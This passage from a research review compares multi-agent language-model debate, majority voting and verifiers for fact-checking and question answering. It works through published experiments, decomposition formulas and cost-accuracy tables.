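*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger gap, but it is harder to interpret. Five different small models answered 270 factual, reasoning and specialist questions. In the debate, each answer had one defender, and GPT-4o picked the winner. In the baseline, called "best single", GPT-4o compared the five answers directly and chose one. The baseline won on 82.5% of questions and the debate on 13.8%, with two other methods sharing the rest. The debate used 2.5 times as many tokens as the baseline.

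Despite its name, the baseline combines five models with a judge, so its result is not evidence for using one model. GPT-4o also decided which method had won, and it may have favored answers it had already chosen. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated the scoring, the two models agreed 68.4% of the time. The baseline's result suggests that a judge can often choose well among independent answers without a debate, but the measured size of the gap between the methods is unreliable.

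Tran and Kiela (2026) matched budgets most directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Their questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and require combining several facts, as HOVER's claims do. They gave a single model and a debate the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens spent on reasoning before the answer. The text that debaters had to read did not count towards the limit, which favours debate.

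With a limit of 1,000 tokens, accuracy averaged 41.8% for the single model and 38.8% for debate across four models and both sets of questions. At 10,000 tokens, the gap was 0.6 points. Debate led by eight points at 100 tokens, but the models could hardly reason within that limit. Debate also did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, scoring 47.0% at 5,000 tokens compared with 41.9% for the single model. Asking the single model for a longer analysis raised its score to 45.5%, so its unused thinking capacity explains most of that difference.

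Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model can read, and *M* the messages that debaters write after reading *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages based on a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. The argument assumes that the single model makes full use of *C*. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words with random ones, a chain of models that solved the question in steps overtook the single model. But adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what a poor search returns, left the single model ahead. The inequality also stops applying if one debater has a source that the single model lacks.

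### Evidence in favour of debate

The literature as a whole is less negative than these studies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the reported gains of groups of models over single models as mixed and generally modest, typically from a few percentage points to 10–15%.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that debate scored slightly higher than self-consistency with equal computing time. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 examination questions from MMLU-Pro. One step-by-step answer scored 64.3%, self-consistency with ten samples 68.7%, and debate among four copies of the model 70.0%. Debate's lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about three points. A method in which models repeatedly merge several drafts into new answers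 scored higher than debate, at 71.4%.

Choi and colleagues fixed the number of debaters at five in their main tests, while Wunderlich and colleagues tried many combinations of debaters and rounds. Accuracy rose as the number of debaters increased to four, then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two debaters and made no noticeable difference with more. Studies may therefore disagree partly because some tested debate in a poor configuration. Choosing the best of many configurations after seeing the scores can also make debate look better than it is.

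In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the instructions given to debaters matter more than the number of debaters. Their systems looked for errors in GPT-4's answers, including answers to a fact-verification task. In each debate, two different models either defended opposite sides, tried to agree, or worked together by adding evidence the other had missed and conceding its sound points.

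The fact-verification task was scored with F2, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to finding every error. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini alone scored 78.7 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.3. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the two models scored 63.8 when they defended opposite sides, 83.4 when they tried to agree and 85.1 when they cooperated. Opposing debaters often misstated the task or made overconfident claims. Averaged over all three tasks, cooperative debate also scored higher than self-consistency with a similar number of tokens, and higher than a majority vote over both models with up to 28 calls.

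Two details weaken this result as support for debate without a verifier. The cooperative version has a judge and a program that checks quotations, so the comparison does not show what the debaters achieved alone. The measure also gives higher scores to systems that report more errors, even if they raise some false alarms. In a single run of the fact-verification task, cooperative debate had an ordinary F1 score of 75.1 or 77.4, depending on the judge, while the two models alone scored 75.8 and 76.9.

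*Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on fact-checking benchmarks. Its system, CARP, splits a claim into parts, plans how to check them and searches Wikipedia in several steps. One team of models then argues for the claim and another against it. Each team reviews the other's statements and may change its position, and a moderator gives the verdict. The table shows macro-F1 when one model fills every role and when two different models share the roles.

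| Models | HOVER, two articles | HOVER, three articles | HOVER, four articles | FEVEROUS, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.648 | 0.612 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.732 | 0.649 | 0.617 | 0.692 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.746 | 0.655 | 0.628 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.641 | 0.726 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.737 | 0.657 | 0.630 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.749 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.732 |

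Mixed models scored higher than the better single model in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. They also made about 50% more calls, because both models drafted every reply before one of them combined the drafts. Lo and colleagues did not test a single model with as many calls, so part of the gain may come from the extra drafts. They also ran each version only once.

Without any evidence, GPT-4o and Claude together scored about three to four points lower than GPT-4o alone, and the moderator tended to answer "refuted" when the models disagreed. Different models can help each other interpret a passage, but without a passage to consult, they may be unable to resolve a disagreement.

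Removing the debate from the Llama and Qwen version of CARP lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the step that rewrites vague parts of a claim so that each can be checked separately lowered them more, by 2.7 to 5.2 points. Much of CARP's performance therefore comes from preparing the claim and finding evidence. An older system, PACAR, scored 0.726 on FEVEROUS with GPT-3.5, the same as CARP with GPT-4o alone.

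### Which differences between debaters matter

Another debater is most likely to help if it is about as accurate as the others but wrong on different claims. Using different models can achieve this. When Zhang and colleagues drew each debater's model at random from a varied set, all five debate methods improved. CARP's gains, though small, also suggest that mixing models helps.

Adding a much weaker model can lower accuracy. In the draft-merging method that Wunderlich and colleagues tested, three copies of Llama 70B scored 70.1% on their own and 67.5% with two copies of the 8B version added. GPT-4o mini also found errors better alone (average F2 of 81.0) than in cooperative debate with the weaker Mistral Small (79.4). If the budget allows, using a stronger model is often better than adding debaters. No method that Wunderlich and colleagues tried brought the 8B model above 53%, while the 70B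 model reached 64.3% in one call.

Giving debaters different evidence can help even when they are copies of one model, as separate search tools did in Tool-MAD. Copies that read the same passages have no new facts to exchange. For the Nigeria claim, a debater with access to World Bank data could supply the 52% figure to others that had found only the 2008 figure. They would still outvote it if it convinced none of them.

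New personas are a weaker source of variety. Choi and colleagues assigned professions such as doctor, psychologist and programmer to copies of Qwen. On medical questions, majority-vote accuracy was 79.4% without personas and 82.4% with them, and debate with personas brought it up to 84.2%. On school mathematics, personas did not improve the vote, and debate lowered accuracy. A suitable role may remind a model of relevant knowledge, but results from Ji's panel suggest that it seldom makes errors independent of one another.

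Extra rounds have the least evidence in their favor. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell as debates grew longer, and Ji found little new content even in the second round. Another round is more promising if debaters search again before it, as in PROClaim.

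## How much a verifier can gain over a majority vote

A majority vote can reject a correct answer that one of the debaters gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A verifier that always recognised the right answer would therefore have gained 14.1 percentage points over the vote. Real verifiers miss some of these answers and reject some correct majority answers.

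### Corrected and spoiled majorities

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues split the gain over voting into parts that researchers can measure separately. They sort the questions, which in fact-checking would be claims, by the debaters' first answers:

- *M* is the share of claims on which the majority is right.
- *H* is the share on which the majority is wrong but at least one debater is right. Zhao and colleagues call this share recoverable headroom.
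- *N* is the share on which no debater is right.

Every claim belongs to exactly one group, so the shares add up to 1. Three rates then describe what the verifier does:

- *R* is the share of the *H* claims that it gets right.
- *I* is the share of the *N* claims that it gets right, with an answer that nobody gave at first.
- *L* is the share of the *M* claims that it gets wrong.

The gain over voting, *G*, is

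*G* = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *M* × *L*

This follows from comparing the verifier's verdict with the majority's on each claim. The verifier gains one claim if it corrects a wrong majority, loses one if it overturns a right majority, and otherwise changes nothing. The corrected claims come from *H* and *N*, which contribute *H* × *R* and *N* × *I*. The spoiled claims all come from *M*, which contributes *M* × *L*.

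Suppose debaters have voted on 1,000 claims. The majority is right on 700, only a minority is right on 180, and no debater is right on 120. A verifier corrects the verdict on half of the 180 and none of the 120.

| First answers | Claims | Right if the verifier spoils 5% | Right if it spoils 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 700 | 665 | 595 |
| Only a minority right | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Nobody right | 120 | 0 | 0 |
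| **Total** | **1,000** | **755** | **685** |

The verifier gains 5.5 points if it spoils 5% of the right majorities and loses 1.5 points if it spoils 15%. It breaks even when the spoiled claims equal the 90 recovered ones:

*L* = (*H* × *R* + *N* × *I*) / *M* = 90 / 700 = 12.9%

Even a good verifier may gain little over a majority vote, because the majority of debaters is right much more often than the minority. A verifier that picked the right verdict 80% of the time whenever at least one debater had given it would fix 144 of the majority's wrong verdicts but overturn 140 of its right ones.

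He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, found that a judge did worse than the majority vote. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions, mostly on reasoning, for two rounds. After the debate, the majority was right on 74.3% of the questions, and at least one model was right on 84.3%. GPT-4o then read the debates that had ended in a split and could overrule the majority. It corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 right ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. With 70 corrections, it would have broken even if it had overturned 5.4% of the right majorities, but it overturned 7.2%.

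A small statistical classifier did better by intervening less. It used signs such as whether the minority had brought new arguments and how many debaters had changed their minds. It corrected 39 wrong majority answers and overturned nine correct ones, a gain of 1.7 points. He, Qiao and colleagues tuned its threshold for each dataset on the same questions they used for scoring, so this gain is probably overstated. The best single threshold for all datasets gave a gain of 1.1 points.

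### Verification as extra votes

Zhao and colleagues also model how a verifier could bring a minority answer to victory. Each possible answer *k* receives a score:

score(*k*) = *κ* × *q*(*k*) + *C*(*k*) + *W*(*k*)

*C*(*k*) is the number of debaters who gave answer *k*. The prior *q*(*k*) is the probability that the deciding model gave that answer before reading the debate, and *κ* is the number of votes this prior is worth. *W*(*k*) is the weight verification adds. Dividing an answer's score by the sum of all scores gives its probability. Without *W*, only the prior and the vote count matter, as in the theorem by Choi and colleagues that discussion adds nothing on average.

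A right minority overtakes a wrong majority if

*W*(right) − *W*(wrong) > [*C*(wrong) + *κ* × *q*(wrong)] − [*C*(right) + *κ* × *q*(right)]

If five debaters refute the earlier claim about Nigeria's urban population and two support it, an even prior of total weight one gives "refuted" a score of 5.5 and "supported" a score of 2.5. The verifier must add a net of more than three votes to "supported" to overturn the majority. If the World Bank figure adds 3.5, "supported" wins by 6.0 to 5.5. If the prior instead puts 80% on "refuted", the scores start at 5.8 and 2.2, and the verifier must add more than 3.6.

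Verification can also increase the correct verdict's share of the weight without changing the outcome. Before verification, "supported" has 2.5 of the 8 units of weight, or 31%. A verifier that adds four units to "supported" and six to "refuted" raises that share to 36%, because 40% of the new weight goes to "supported". "Refuted" still wins, by 11.5 to 6.5.

No model stores such a weight, and anyone could choose a value of *W* after seeing a verdict to explain it. The formula is useful only if experiments can measure the effect of evidence separately from the number of votes.

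### Changing the evidence but not the answers

Zhao and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, in debates with four debaters and five rounds. The tasks, none of which involved fact-checking, were competition mathematics, graduate science questions (GPQA) and exam questions in subjects such as accounting and medicine (MMLU-Redux).

The experiment on the effect of evidence used 50 saved debates per model on GPQA and 50 on MMLU-Redux. The first answers in every debate included a right one and a wrong one. The experiment varied only the messages that the debater read from others, and kept the question, the debater, its first answer and the set of proposed answers the same. The table gives the percentage of right answers after three messages.

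| Model and questions | Neutral messages | Support for the right answer | Support with the answer withheld | Reasoning from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 32 | 46 | 34 | 14 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Redux | 38 | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| OLMo, GPQA | 30 | 86 | 30 | 30 |
| OLMo, MMLU-Redux | 30 | 88 | 30 | 20 |

Support for the right answer doubled accuracy on average, but OLMo accounts for most of the increase. A model that repeats the answer it gets from three others would produce the same result, so this test is weak evidence of verification.

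In a second test that addresses that objection, the researchers took one right and one wrong line of reasoning, removed every mention of an answer and made the two equally long. In all four combinations, the model favoured the right answer more after the right reasoning than after the wrong reasoning. The published averages also imply that the wrong reasoning did little harm compared with a neutral message. The models therefore responded to the content of an argument, at least when the argument didn't state which answer it supported.

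When debaters that had started with a wrong answer read a full argument from a debater that was right, the argument shifted their probabilities on GPQA about as much as two short messages endorsing the right answer. On MMLU-Redux, it shifted them more than three such messages did. A good argument can therefore outweigh a small majority, though a short message is only a rough stand-in for a vote.

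### Discussion or a final reading

When a debate ends with a judge, the gain might come entirely from the judge. To check this, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a majority vote with a judge to settle ties, to the saved answers from every round. The table shows percentages averaged over four teams of debaters and five benchmarks.

| Answers used | Majority right | Right with a judge for ties | At least one debater right | Unanimous |
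|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 76.1 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| After round 1 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 85.3 | 72.1 |
| After round 2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| After round 3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 91.7 |
| After round 5 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 95.8 |

The judge added less than half a point on the first answers, and three rounds of discussion added another two points. But the judge read only tied votes, which made up 8.8% of the cases at the start, so the control cannot show that discussion beats a judge who reads every disagreement in the first answers.

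Discussion also reduced how much a verifier could gain. At the start, a verifier that picked perfectly among the proposed answers could have gained 7.9 points over the vote. After five rounds it could have gained only 1.1, because the debaters had abandoned many right answers along with the wrong ones. The loss was much larger in the tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, where at least one of ten copies of Ministral had the right answer to 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the team's final answer was right on only 20.7%.

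In one Qwen team's first vote on 300 MMLU-Redux questions, the majority was right on 217, only a minority was right on 35, and no member was right on 48. The debate recovered the right answer on 16 of the 35, found it on two of the 48, and lost it on six of the 217. By the identity, the net gain was 16 + 2 − 6 = 12 questions, or four percentage points. On the MATH500 problems, however, every OLMo team finished with lower accuracy than its own first vote, despite starting with 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom.

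Debate also beat a majority vote over 20 independent answers, by 3.2 points with Qwen and 1.9 with OLMo. But with Qwen, 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from one set of 60 questions on morality. In repeated runs, debate's score on that set differed from the main result by almost 18 points, so this comparison is weak.

### Two possible verdicts

If a claim can only be supported or refuted, then whenever the debaters disagree, at least one of them has the right verdict. *N* then consists entirely of unanimous errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) calls such an error false consensus when every judge accepts the same false claim. Unanimous errors often have a common cause. In one chemistry question from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, while the expected answer was per gram.

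A verifier that only chooses between the debaters' verdicts cannot correct an error they all share. It needs new evidence, and even that may not be enough. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical examination questions on which eight answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

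This verifier would change many right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, which is the lowest of the three error rates. At the most favourable of the published rates, acting on the evidence would change 36 wrong answers and 29 right ones. At the least favourable, it would change 19 wrong and 48 right. On multiple-choice questions, it may also replace one wrong answer with another. A system would do better to send these cases to a person than to replace the answer automatically.

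When there are few possible verdicts, a verifier's headroom over a majority vote can also come from lucky guesses. DebateCV, for example, assigns the debaters opposing sides, so the judge sees both answers whatever the debaters know. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that models almost never all failed on the same GPQA question when they could choose from a list, but they all failed on 12.7% of questions when they had to write their own answers. A correct verdict reached by chance comes with no good argument, so the verifier has to supply one.

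### Four possible verdicts

AVeriTeC has four verdicts, so debaters can disagree and still all be wrong. For example, some may say "supported" and others "refuted" when the gold verdict is "conflicting evidence". This is a realistic risk, because Usmanova and colleagues found several models that never gave the "conflicting evidence" verdict.

Model judges can give one-sided verdicts even when they have complete evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of three model judges read the gold evidence for 150 claims with conflicting evidence and gave a one-sided verdict on 28. Four newer models, tested one at a time, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but made an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refuted" with an average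 confidence of 0.96.

A different question may let a verifier supply the missing verdict. When the researcher asked two of the newer judges from scratch whether the evidence was materially two-sided, they answered yes on about two-thirds of the claims where they had made this mistake. They also answered yes on up to 12% of the claims they had correctly called supported or refuted.

Whether that false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how rare the conflicting-evidence verdict is. Only 38 of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims have it. Suppose a judge gives a one-sided verdict on 11 of them and correctly decides 350 of the supported and refuted claims. Changing the verdict whenever the judge sees two sides would correct about seven of the 11. A 2% false-alarm rate would cancel that gain, and a 10% rate would make 35 correct verdicts wrong. The answer to the extra question could still be a useful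 reason to look at the claim again.

### Another debater or a verifier

An additional debater can turn a wrong majority into a right one, or it can give a right answer that no other debater gave. In the second case, accuracy improves only if something selects that answer. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose a new debater is right on 40 of the 120 claims that everyone else got wrong and changes no majority. Headroom rises from 180 claims to 220, but a majority vote is no more accurate. A verifier that recovers half of the headroom would get 20 more verdicts right. Keeping the original debaters and using a better verifier, one that recovers two-thirds of the 180 instead of half, would add 30.

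A less accurate model can therefore be the best debater to add. Zhao and colleagues made hundreds of variants of each model by slightly changing its weights, then chose teams for coverage, so that members answered different questions correctly. On 278 of 300 mathematics problems, at least one of the four variants with the highest individual scores was right. For a team chosen for coverage, which included two members ranked 25th, the figure was 283. In five runs across all the benchmarks, teams chosen for coverage beat ordinary debate by one to two points.

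Average error correlations between pairs of debaters, like those Ji reported, are a poor guide to how often no debater has the right answer. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all claims, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three might never be wrong together, or they might all be wrong on a quarter of the claims. Chen proves that pairwise correlations are not enough to distinguish such cases. The share of claims on which every model is wrong has to be counted directly. One minus that share is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the models' answers can reach.

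When no model gives the correct verdict in fact-checking, better evidence may help more than additional models. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested many systems on 1,752 biomedical claims with three possible verdicts. Majority votes reached a macro-F1 of 0.40 to 0.48. A perfect verifier, which picks the correct verdict whenever any system has given it, would have reached 0.62 and still left many claims wrong. In a separate test, gold evidence raised the average macro-F1 of three language models from 0.33 to 0.65, while retrieved abstracts raised it only to 0.34.

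A different kind of model can also supply right answers that a language model misses, but a bad rule for combining their verdicts can waste the gain. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired language models with an entailment model on scientific claims. The entailment model correctly judged 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong, 168 that Llama 3.1 did and 153 that Mistral did. The combined system answered "not enough evidence" whenever the two models disagreed. Every claim in the SciFact test was either supported or contradicted, so this rule discarded the right verdict whenever only one model had it, and accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points.

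A team can find out which problem it has by running its debaters once on a few hundred labelled claims and counting *M*, *H* and *N* from their first verdicts. If *N* is large, the team should look for better evidence or for debaters that fail on different claims. If *H* is large, a verifier is the better choice, provided a test on the same claims shows that it corrects more majority verdicts than it spoils.

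## When to call the verifier

A verifier that corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong can still be useless if the system calls it at the wrong time. A designer has to decide which claims to call it on, and whether to call it before or after the debaters see each other's answers.

### Replacing a ballot, adding one or overriding the result

When a panel has an odd number of models, *k*, and two possible verdicts, a verifier can replace one model's vote, add its own vote or override the panel's decision.

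Replacing one ballot matters only when the vote is pivotal, which for seven models means four to three. The proof takes two lines:

1. Replacing one ballot changes the number of votes for "supported" by at most one.
2. "Supported" wins with (*k* + 1)/2 votes and loses with (*k* − 1)/2, so the result can change only if the count was one of these two numbers.

On all other claims, even a perfect verifier has no effect. The expected change in accuracy is therefore

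change = P(pivotal) × [P(corrects | pivotal) − P(spoils | pivotal)]

where the last two terms are the chances that the new ballot turns a wrong majority into a right one, or the reverse.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu measured these quantities on code. Seven judges from seven companies voted independently on whether each of 600 programs was correct. The verifier ran a fixed fifth of each program's tests, so it could miss bugs that only the other tests would reveal. The vote was four to three on 98 programs. The majority was right on 65.3% of those and on 85.5% of the rest. Replacing one judge's ballot with the verifier's raised accuracy on the 98 programs by 5.83 points, averaged over the seven judges it could replace. Over all 600, the gain is

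98/600 × 5.83 = 0.95 points

The 95% interval for the 5.83 points runs from −1.1 to +12.6. It includes zero, so the verifier may not have helped at all.

The gain also depends on which judge the verifier replaces. In a four-to-three vote, replacing a judge can change the result only if that judge voted with the majority. Even a verifier that was always right would have added only about 3.2 points on these programs if it replaced a judge at random.

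Adding the verifier's ballot to a four-to-three vote makes it five to three or four to four, so the ballot's effect depends on the rule for ties. If a tie leaves the original verdict in place, the ballot never changes the verdict. If the verifier settles ties, it decides every four-to-three case.

An override can change correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, so it should depend on some sign that the majority is likely to be wrong. The most obvious sign is a close vote.

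### One round of discussion removes most close votes

Shu then had the judges debate for three rounds. In each round, every judge read the other six judges' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, then voted again. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Votes | Unanimous | Four to three | Majority right | Results the verifier changed |
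|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | 91.8% | 8 of 2,037 |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 92.4% | 0 of 2,037 |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% | 0 of 2,037 |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% | 0 of 2,037 |

For the last column, the verifier replaced each of the seven judges in turn on each program, for a total of 2,037 replacements. All eight changes before debate were corrections, but they came from only two programs, each with four majority ballots to replace.

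Debate barely changed how often the panel was wrong, but it made the errors harder to detect from the votes. Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and 16 of those votes were split. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and all of those votes were unanimous. A system that sends split votes to a person would have caught 16 errors before the debate and none after it.

In the first round, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had just seen. One judge correctly found a bug but then switched to the majority's verdict, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

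Shu repeated the first round with different information to find out whether the arguments had persuaded the judges. All the figures below are for the same 280 programs, and those in the last two rows are calculated from the published shares of the increase.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
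| Only a request to take a second look | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Having judges take a second look without any peers produced about 80% of the increase in agreement, so most of the increase did not require a debate. A fact-checking system that asks each model to review its own answer before voting could lose its close votes in the same way. When judges saw random verdicts unrelated to the programs, 89.5% of their changes followed the random majority. Adding the real reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. The reasons were short excerpts, so longer arguments might have persuaded more judges.

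Unreadable replies could have distorted the results. Once a judge failed to give a readable verdict on a program, Shu dropped that program from all later rounds. This removed 277 of the 600 programs in the first round. The judges had split four to three on 31.1% of those programs, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. Comparing all 600 programs before debate with only the remaining ones afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points.

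Following the same 291 programs avoids that error, but most of these programs are easy cases, and they include only ten of the original 98 close votes. The eight corrections therefore probably understate what the verifier could do before debate, and the experiment shows little about how debate affects the most disputed programs. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

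In a smaller test on mathematics, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven. Nobody has repeated the experiment on factual claims. Still, a fact-checking system that uses discuss-and-vote debate can save the first verdicts with almost no extra work and call the verifier on them before discussion starts. DebateCV does not have the problem in the same form because its debaters must defend opposite sides throughout.

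### Overruling a majority

Models sometimes still disagree after discussion. In the *Minority Sentinel* experiments of He, Qiao and colleagues, 686 of 1,754 questions still had a two-to-one vote after two rounds. The three models had different roles, and one was told to resist conformity, which may explain why they converged less than Shu's judges.

The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, or about one in four. A rule for overriding the majority therefore helps only if it picks cases well enough that more than half of its overrides are right. The table compares the two methods discussed earlier, GPT-4o without training for this task and a cautious classifier, with two simpler ones.

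| Rule for overriding | Right | Wrong | Share right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Simple trained classifier (logistic regression) | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.7 points |
| Cautious trained classifier (decision trees) | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |

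The cautious classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right and overrides the majority only when that probability is above a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across the six datasets. He, Qiao and colleagues chose each threshold so that at least 95% of correct majorities would not be overridden.

Of the classifier's 22 signs, the most useful were how often the debaters endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight came from GPT-4o's assessment of the debate, such as a score for each side's reasoning, and removing them reduced the gain only from 1.7 to 1.4 points. GPT-4o's opinion was therefore safer as one input among several than as the final decision.

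TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is the closest of the six datasets to fact-checking. The minority was right on 21 of its 210 questions. The classifier overrode the majority three times and was right each time, but three cases are too few to show how reliable it would be on factual claims.

In six of the nine wrong overrides, the minority behaved just like a correct minority, for example by holding its position and bringing new arguments. A debater assigned a side does this whether or not it is right, so these signs would probably be less useful in a judged debate.

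### Debating only when sources disagree

A system can also save money by skipping the debate on easy claims. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, use disagreement between sources to decide. Their system retrieves up to ten articles about a health claim, and GPT-4o records three things about each:

- *r* is 1 if the article covers the main subjects of the claim, and 0 otherwise.
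- *w* is a weight from 0 to 6, with one point for each expected part of a scientific paper, such as an experimental setup, statistical significance or limitations.
- *v* is +1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it.

The agreement score is

σ = sum of (*r* × *w* × *v*) / sum of (*r* × *w*)

The verdict is "supported" if σ is at least 0.7 and "refuted" if σ is −0.7 or lower. Claims in between go to debate. At 0.7, 85% of the weight is on one side. For example, three supporting articles with weights of 5, 4 and 4 and one refuting article with a weight of 2 give σ = 11/15 = 0.73, so there is no debate. If the refuting article had a weight of 3, σ would be 10/16 = 0.63, and the claim would go to debate.

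One debater then receives the supporting articles, and the other receives the refuting ones. A judge gives a verdict as soon as one side convinces it, or after five rounds.

| | SciFact | TREC-Health | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled without debate | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |
| Macro-F1 on those claims | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.840 |
| Macro-F1 on all claims, no debates | 0.855 | 0.783 | 0.743 |
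| Macro-F1 on all claims, with debates | 0.831 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| StepByStep, a system without debate | 0.878 | 0.806 | 0.810 |

The system skipped debate on half to two-thirds of the claims. Debating the rest raised macro-F1 by 8.1 points on HealthFC and 3.1 on TREC-Health, but lowered it by 2.4 on SciFact. StepByStep, which asks questions and searches in several turns, was almost as good on the first two datasets and better on SciFact. Chen, Tsai and Peng report the best of three runs for each method. They did not test debate on every claim, so it is unclear whether skipping debates lowered accuracy.

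Giving both debaters the same number of articles, however uneven the evidence is, may hurt the debates. Eight supporting and two refuting articles of equal weight give σ = 0.6, which triggers a debate with two articles on each side. The judge receives only the debaters' arguments, which may not include the fact that supporting articles were four times as common. All three datasets contain only supported and refuted claims, so the results do not show what happens when the right verdict is "not enough evidence".

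### Predicting when a debate will help

When a single model answers first, there is no vote to show disagreement. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) starts a debate if the model's confidence in its first answer is at or below a threshold. This method can miss errors because models are often confident when they are wrong.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, try to detect hesitation in the answer itself. They tested the method on general question answering, not on fact-checking. It works as follows:

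1. The model answers with step-by-step reasoning, then has to argue against its own answer and give a confidence score for each side.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, including words that express doubt or contrast.
3. A small classifier combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the answer is probably right, or wrong in a way that a debate would not correct.
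4. If the score is below 0.7, two debaters and a judge take over. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The table gives accuracy on the three text datasets, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. All methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Method | MedQA (medicine) | MMLU (examinations) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% (653) | 86.8% (764) | 71.3% (618) |
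| Self-consistency, five answers | 77.3% (3,482) | 88.2% (3,772) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% (4,034) | 89.5% (3,348) | 76.4% (3,446) |
| Debate below a confidence of 0.8 | 79.2% (1,161) | 88.3% (901) | 72.6% (812) |
| iMAD | 82.0% (1,300) | 89.2% (1,010) | 84.8% (1,025) |

iMAD used about 70% fewer tokens than debating every question and was about as accurate or better. The 92% saving that Fan and colleagues advertise comes from a comparison with a much more expensive form of group debate.

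Skipping a debate can raise accuracy because debates sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones. On MedQA, debating every question would have corrected 11.9% of all answers and made 6.6% wrong. iMAD debated only 13.5% of the questions, which corrected 7.1% of all answers and made 1.7% wrong, but it missed the other 4.8 points of possible corrections. On MMLU, it missed about half of the possible corrections because wrong answers there were often fluent and confident.

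*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task about how arguments relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Limiting debate to the least certain cases meant that only 14% of all cases were debated.

The value of confidence is less clear on factual claims. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested a cheap model that checks whether a document supports a claim. When the model's confidence was low, a program used the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. On 495 claims, this combination had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims) of 74.1% and cost $2.92 per thousand claims. Astra alone scored 73.8% and cost $8.93 per thousand.

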